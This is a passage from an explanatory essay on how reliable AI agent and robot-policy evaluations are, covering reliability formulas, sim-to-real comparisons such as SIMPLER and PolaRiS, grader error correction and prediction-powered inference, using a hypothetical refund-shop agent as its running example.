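- *Tasks.* Some requests are harder, and each agent has its own strengths and weaknesses.
- *Environment versions.* One agent may do well with an impatient simulated customer, while another does better with a vague one.
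- *Graders.* A grader may be lenient towards everyone, or only towards agents that write confidently.
- *Repeated runs.* The same agent may succeed on a request once and fail it the next time.

Which of these count as error depends on whether the claim is about the agents' ranking or their scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with AI raters, distinguishes *relative error*, which changes the ranking, from *absolute error*, which also includes shifts that affect all scores equally. For example, a grader that gives every agent 5 extra points makes every score too high without changing the ranking.

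The reliability of a ranking is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between agents:

reliability = A / (A + T/n_t + V/n_v + G/n_g + L/(n_t·n_v))

A is the variance between agents, and T, V and G measure how far the agents' relative performance depends on the task, environment version and grader. L is the leftover variance, including chance, and each n is the number of tasks, versions or graders. Suppose, in squared percentage points, that A = 100, T = 400, V = 50, G = 25 and L = 1,600, and that each agent attempts every request once in every environment version. (These values are also invented.)

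| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 100 requests, one environment version, one grader | 0.51 |
| 1,000 requests, one environment version, one grader | 0.57 |
| 100 requests, three environment versions, two graders | 0.72 |

Using ten times as many requests barely improves reliability, because every run still uses the same environment and grader. Using three versions of the environment and two graders improves it much more, with less than a third as many runs. But if customers are overly polite in all three versions, agreement between the versions isn't evidence of how the agent would handle rude customers. High reliability means that similar tests would give similar results, but those results could all be wrong about the real shop.

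### How reliable current rankings are

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to results from several agent leaderboards. The main data were 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, from the same leaderboard project that compared the harnesses above. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular harness), but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models across harnesses.

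Teams that will use the tested model and harness together can rely on the higher figures, at least for ranking systems on similar tasks, while the lower figures are the relevant ones for teams that plan to put the model in their own harness. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on the least reliable benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153.

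Most of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are rough. On that benchmark, the estimated agreement between harnesses was 0.151, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577. The analysis doesn't treat graders as a separate factor, so it can't show whether a model did well on a benchmark because it suited the tasks or because it suited the grader.

Repeating runs reduces only the part of the error that changes from run to run. If a single run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability

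kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that reliability on three tasks was 0.39 with one run and 0.76 with five, and that reaching 0.8 would take about six runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A lead of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be due to chance.

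Different requests of the same kind can't replace repeated runs, because they may differ in difficulty. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of network configuration, differences between instances of the same task template accounted for 33% to 86% of the variation in scores. The refund test needs several broken-kettle cases with different dates and order histories, each run several times.

Repeated runs can also show whether the agent or the grader is inconsistent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same test of a coding agent five times. About 60% of the variation in the overall score came from formal checks of whether the agent had finished the task, and much less came from the judges' ratings. The agent passed these checks every time in 15 of 32 test cases, never in one, and only sometimes in the other 16. A builder could start by reading the transcripts of those 16. But a grader that makes the same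 mistake every time adds no variation, so only regrading can reveal it.

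## Checking the test against the real world and correcting the score

Even after repairing the simulated shop and its grader, the builder doesn't know how well the score predicts real work. To find out, the builder needs *paired trials*, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks in a real shop and in the simulated one. The real shop could let the agent handle 100 requests, with staff ready to reverse its mistakes, and the builder could then recreate each request in the simulation. Comparing the results shows how far to trust the simulation and can help correct its scores.

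### Correct rankings and correct success rates

A simulation that is too easy can still rank agents correctly. Suppose three refund agents succeed on 80%, 65% and 50% of simulated requests, but on 60%, 45% and 30% of real ones. The simulation is good enough for choosing an agent, but not for planning how many staff are needed to handle its failures. A simulation can also get the success rates nearly right but the ranking wrong, as when two agents score 46% and 47% in simulation but 48% and 45% on real requests.

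*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) found a similar split in marketing, where simulated customers chose between two versions of a message. Even when the simulated customers preferred the same version as real customers, they reacted more strongly to the difference. Such a simulation can help a company discard versions that are likely to do worse, but not estimate how much a change will earn.

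Much of the best evidence on this subject comes from robotics, where researchers have run thousands of paired trials. They test *robot models*, AI models that take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's movements. (Roboticists call them policies.)

### SIMPLER and its measures of agreement

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot setups, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They wanted to reproduce the relative performance of robot-control models without copying the real setups exactly. They replayed recorded arm movements in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path. They also put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and matched the colours and textures of the objects and the arm to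 the real ones. The published version reports over 1,500 paired evaluations in eight families of tasks.

A common measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. It doesn't test whether the rates are equal. For the three refund agents above, r is 1 although every simulated rate is 20 points too high. Li and colleagues point out that a simulation can also rank every model correctly and still have an r below 1 because the points form a curve. They also note that small chance differences can change r drastically when the models have similar real success rates.

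They therefore added the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For models i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ,

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality put them in different orders, and 0 otherwise

MMRV is the average, over all models, of each model's largest V. Reversing two models therefore adds little if their real success rates are 50% and 52%, but a lot if they are 20% and 90%. An MMRV of 0 means no pair is in the wrong order.

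The table compares three ways of predicting how six robot models would perform on three kinds of real task.

| Method | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, matched to the real scene | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| SIMPLER, averaged over scenes with randomly varied appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Error in predicting recorded demonstrations, with no simulation | 0.308 | 0.375 |

Making only part of the scene realistic didn't always help. In a smaller test with three models and a drawer, adding the real background left MMRV at 0.087. Adding a realistic drawer as well raised it to 0.142, and it fell to 0.050 only when the arm also looked realistic. The researchers suspect that mismatched parts confuse the models.

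The correlation is also high partly because of which models were chosen. Three of the six were the same model at different stages of training, including one from the beginning. A simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to distinguish a trained model from an almost untrained one.

### Robot models that SIMPLER's developers hadn't tested

*AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER with real trials for six robot models, five of which were not in the original comparison. The table gives successes in 50 attempts on three of the tasks.

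| Robot model | Close drawer, real | Close drawer, simulated | Eggplant to basket, real | Eggplant to basket, simulated | Eggplant to sink, real | Eggplant to sink, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 49 | 23 | 38 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenVLA | 46 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open π0 | 45 | 24 | 7 | 45 | 47 | 6 |
| SuSIE | 13 | 41 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Octo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

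SuSIE was the best model at closing the simulated drawer, but it was far behind three others on the real one. A developer who relied on this simulation would have chosen SuSIE, which failed to close the real drawer about three times in four. SuSIE's largest V, with MiniVLA, is (49 − 13)/50 = 0.72. The largest values for the six models, in the order of the table, are 0.72, 0.66, 0.64, 0.72, 0 and 0, so MMRV is 0.46.

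An average can hide such errors. Open π0's simulated success rate was off by more than 75 percentage points on each of the two eggplant tasks, but the errors were in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. Across both tasks, it succeeded in 51 of 100 simulated attempts and 54 of 100 real ones.

Some of the disagreement may come from inexact simulated copies of the real scenes rather than from SIMPLER's method. *AutoEval* built its own simulated drawer by following SIMPLER's instructions, and its real sink only resembled the one in SIMPLER. The simulated and real results were much closer for opening the drawer. Still, a new user of SIMPLER would face the same problem, and a good correlation for one group of models evidently gives little assurance of one for the next.

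The researchers' own solution was to reduce the human time that real trials require. A trained classifier judges whether each attempt succeeded, and a second robot model puts the objects back. Compared with trials run by people, the results had an average r of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.015, and the trials took over 99% less human time. The shop could automate part of its real testing in the same way, though it would still need real customers.

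### PolaRiS and later comparisons

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a short video of a real scene into a three-dimensional simulation, with less than 20 minutes of human work per scene. Unlike SIMPLER, which pastes in a flat background, PolaRiS can show the scene from a moving camera on the robot's wrist, a view that most current robot models need. The researchers tested five models in six scenes, running each model in each scene 20 times in the real world (600 real attempts in all) and 50 times in simulation. The average correlation between real and simulated results was 0.83.

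Without extra training, the models' simulated results correlated too weakly with the real ones to rank the models accurately. The researchers therefore briefly trained each model on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes, then compared the trained model's results in simulation with the original model's results on the real robot. The training helps the models cope with small visual differences, but too much of it lowered the correlation again. A shop that buys access to a closed model may be unable to train it, and training a refund agent on the simulated shop could teach it habits that the original agent doesn't have.

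PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a large set of real-world comparisons. This comes from only four models, so by the usual approximation the true correlation could be anywhere above about 0.3. The simulated tasks involved only rigid objects, while RoboArena includes soft ones.

Jain and colleagues claim that their simulation ranks models well, not that its success rates are accurate. One of the five models did much worse in simulation, relative to the others, than its real performance would suggest. When the researchers randomly varied friction, mass and the arm's control settings, every model's success rate fell, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher. They also tried LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark. Nearly all the models scored between 90% and 95% on it, too close together for a useful ranking, even though some were good and others poor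 on real robots.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five robot models and matching real tasks. It used 1,115 real attempts and 11,800 simulated ones, with changes to the scene's appearance, layout, instruction wording or object. In the table, Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r calculated from ranks instead of success rates.

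| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's r of 0.402 is less than half the figure from its original study. The models and tasks were different, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. The differences between simulators are also uncertain, since swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.9. Each average also combines very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed.

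The study also checked whether the same changes hurt performance in simulation and on real robots. On real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts. REALM was the only simulator in which all four changes ranked in the same order as on real robots. The refund shop could make the same check by measuring how much forgetful customers and tool timeouts each lower the agent's success rate in simulation and in real use. If timeouts hurt the agent far more in simulation, the simulated tool is probably unrealistic.

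Some newer simulators are AI models that predict what the robot's camera would see next. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulated ranking of eight robot models closely matched their real-world ranking, and the correlation improved with more trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, with simulated scores slightly too high. But its tests used starting positions from the same range as the simulator's training data, which makes prediction easier. When Jain and colleagues tried a different simulator of this kind on varied scenes, it often generated false outcomes when the robot touched an object, and MMRV was 0.23.

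Many tests have not been compared with real-world trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that write code to control robots, notes that most results come from simulation with no paired real trials.

For software agents, the evidence that pairs simulated results with real ones includes the τ-bench studies with people and OpenAI's forecasts of misconduct. Other builders could follow Williams and colleagues and check whether a simulation predicts a new model's rates better than the previous model's real rates do. If a refund test predicts next month's success rate less accurately than last month's rate does, it isn't much use for forecasting.

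Other checks on simulated users can't replace a check of how the agents rank. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made simulated users favour one agent, the agents' ranking changed, but none of four existing sets of checks for user simulators detected the favouritism.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the builder knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a short calculation can remove their average effect. The earlier formula was score = E·s + (1 − E)·f, with s and f as the grader's true and false pass rates. Solving it for E, the true success rate in the test, gives

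E = (score − f) / (s − f)

For the refund test, the formula gives (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60, the true rate in the simulated shop. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It works only if s is larger than f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders, using a sample that people have also graded to estimate s and f.

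The correction can be large. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several AI judges on 292 runs by web agents. Experts had judged 32% of the runs successful. One judge passed 88% of the successes, but only 65.3% of the runs it passed were real successes. These figures imply that f was about 0.22 and that the judge would have reported a success rate of 43%. The judges that wrote out their verdicts were stricter. They passed 35% to 65% of the successes and would have reported success rates of at most 27%. The formula would correct all of these scores to 32%, but only because s and f were measured on the same runs.

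In practice, s and f are estimates, and errors in them carry over into E. Suppose the builder assumes s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, but one of these is wrong:

| True error rates | True success rate behind a score of 0.65 |
|---|---|
| s = 0.95, f = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| s = 0.95, f = 0.10 | 0.65 |
| s = 0.95, f = 0.30 | 0.54 |
| s = 0.90, f = 0.20 | 0.64 |
| s = 1.00, f = 0.20 | 0.56 |

For small errors, overstating s by 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 0.01 × E/(s − f), here 0.008. Overstating f by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01 × (1 − E)/(s − f), here 0.005. The correction also multiplies chance variation in the score by 1/(s − f), which is 1.33 for the refund grader but 11 for a judge with s − f = 0.09, as Fiedler found for one pairing of judge and model. A one-point change in that judge's score would move the corrected rate by 11 points, which makes the correction useless for that judge.

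A grader can also be too inaccurate for its score to be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges of agents that handle real transactions. The judges caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had found. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. If a grader passes everything, the score is 1 and the formula gives a success rate of at least 100%, whatever the value of f. The paper also warns against mixing units. An error rate for kinds of defect, or for single criteria, can't be used to correct a score that counts whole runs.

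A corrected score needs a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in s and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculates one by repeatedly resampling its main data and its estimates of the classifier's error rates, applying the formula each time. Suppose the refund shop has 400 automatically graded runs and estimated s and f from 60 successes and 40 failures that experts graded separately. The 95% margin around 0.60 is about ±0.10, and unlimited automatic grading would reduce it only to ±0.08.

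The experts' verdicts alone would also give a margin of about ±0.10 if those 100 runs were a random sample. The formula wastes information because it uses the verdicts only to measure the grader and leaves out the success rate the experts found directly. The formula is more useful when the builder already has reliable error rates from many earlier runs of the same agent. Otherwise, the method in the next section makes better use of expert grading.

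### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the real results and uses the simulation to make them more precise. The estimate of the real success rate is

R ≈ real mean on paired tasks + λ × (simulated mean on other tasks − simulated mean on paired tasks)

The bracket shows whether the paired tasks happened to be easier or harder than usual in simulation. If they were easier, the real mean is probably a little too high as well, and λ sets how much to adjust it. A simulation that always scores 20 points too high does not affect the corrected score, because the 20 points appear in both simulated means and cancel.

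Suppose the agent passes 65% of 1,000 simulated requests. On 100 other requests, it passes 66% in the simulated shop and 46% in the real one:

| | Passed in the real shop | Failed in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 42 | 24 |
| Failed in simulation | 4 | 30 |

With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.46 + (0.65 − 0.66) = 0.45. This is the original version of the method, and here it is slightly less precise than ignoring the simulation. *PPI++* (2023) instead chooses λ from the data. The best value is

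λ = (c / v) × N / (N + n)

where n is the number of paired tasks, N is the number of other simulated tasks, v is the variance of the simulated results, and c measures how far the paired results rise and fall together. In this case v = 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224 and c = 0.42 − 0.66 × 0.46 = 0.116, so λ is about 0.47.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests alone (λ = 0) | 0.460 | 0.050 |
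| λ = 1 | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| λ = 0.47 | 0.455 | 0.044 |

Without simulation, the shop would need 128 real requests to get a standard error of 0.044. The 1,000 extra simulated runs therefore add as much precision as 28 more real requests would, and a million would add only as much as about 32. The gain is limited by how well the paired results agree. In the next table, the success rates stay the same but the number of requests that pass in both shops changes.

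| Passed in both | Standard error with the best λ | Equivalent number of real requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 42 | 0.044 | 128 |
| 46 | 0.039 | 166 |

If 30 requests succeed in both the simulation and the real shop, that is roughly what chance would produce if the results were unrelated, so the simulation adds no information. If 46 succeed in both, every request that succeeds in the real shop also succeeds in simulation. The simulated success rate is 66% in every row, so the rate alone can't show how useful the simulation is.

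Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to robots picking up objects. They used 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 simulated ones. For one robot model, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For another model, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

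They then repeated the π0 analysis without the hardest of its four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, although the robot, model and simulator were the same. The simulation predicted that the hard position was harder than the others, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions. Likewise, a simulated shop might predict that forbidden refunds are harder than allowed ones, but that prediction wouldn't help if every request in the test were allowed.

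The researchers raised the correlation by running many simulated attempts for each real one, with slightly different starting positions, and averaging the results. The refund shop could run each paired request ten times in simulation, so one lucky or unlucky run matters less.

The shop should also choose the paired requests at random from the same population as the other simulated requests. If staff give the agent only easy requests in the live trial, the estimate will describe easy requests. Badithela and colleagues could meet this condition only approximately, because their extra simulated objects came from a different collection than their 120 real ones.

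*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses the method, combining real and simulated trials of delicate robot tasks. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for it, with a case study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the records of agents' runs, so AI verdicts take the place of simulated runs. In the refund shop's grading example, treating the 100 expert verdicts as the "real" results and the 400 automatic ones as the "simulated" results would reduce the margin from ±0.10 to about ±0.07.

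When the shop uses the method to estimate real success, an expert should grade the real runs. The simulated runs can keep their automatic verdicts, because the paired sample corrects for grading and environment errors together. The shop still needs the two-by-two comparison to learn whether to fix the grading or the environment.

The corrected figure is an average for one agent, so it doesn't show which requests have inaccurate simulated results. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every result won't correct these errors, because simulated scores can be too high at one level of difficulty and too low at another, as they were in the retail tasks of Seshadri and colleagues. A shop that starts to receive harder requests would therefore need a new paired sample.

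### What a report should state

A reader can use a score properly only if the report says what it claims and how anyone checked it. For the refund agent, the main entries might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Under the current policy, this version of the agent correctly settles about 46% of English chat requests (95% interval 37% to 54%). |
| Known differences from reality | Simulated customers never give up, and staff never change an order during a conversation. |
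| Grader error rates | Experts graded 100 simulated runs. The grader passed 57 of 60 successes and 8 of 40 failures. |
| Paired sample | 100 requests chosen at random from one month. 42 passed in both shops, 24 only in simulation, 4 only in the real shop and 30 in neither. Experts graded the real runs. |
| When the check expires | A new model, harness, tool, refund policy, grader or user simulator, or a clear change in the kinds of request. |

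The known differences between the test and the real world should include combinations of problems. Liu and colleagues point out that problems can occur together in real use, such as unclear input and a delay. A test that includes each problem only separately may still be too easy.

Readers can calculate the correlation and λ themselves if they have all four counts for the paired sample, but not if they have only the two success rates. They can also see from the sample size what the check can't cover, such as rare double refunds.

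A paired sample describes one agent in one period, which is why the expiry conditions matter. The robot results show that a simulation can be roughly right for one model and badly wrong for another, so replacing the model requires new paired trials. Results from real tests can also change over time. In *AutoEval*, one robot's measured success fell after about eight hours of continuous use, probably because its motors had overheated. The researchers began pausing the robot for 20 minutes every six hours, and found similar results when they repeated some tests two months later.

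The shop could also handle a few real requests each month as a warning system. With 30 requests, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so this check would reveal a sudden collapse but not a gradual decline. After any of the changes listed in the table, the shop should repeat the full paired sample.
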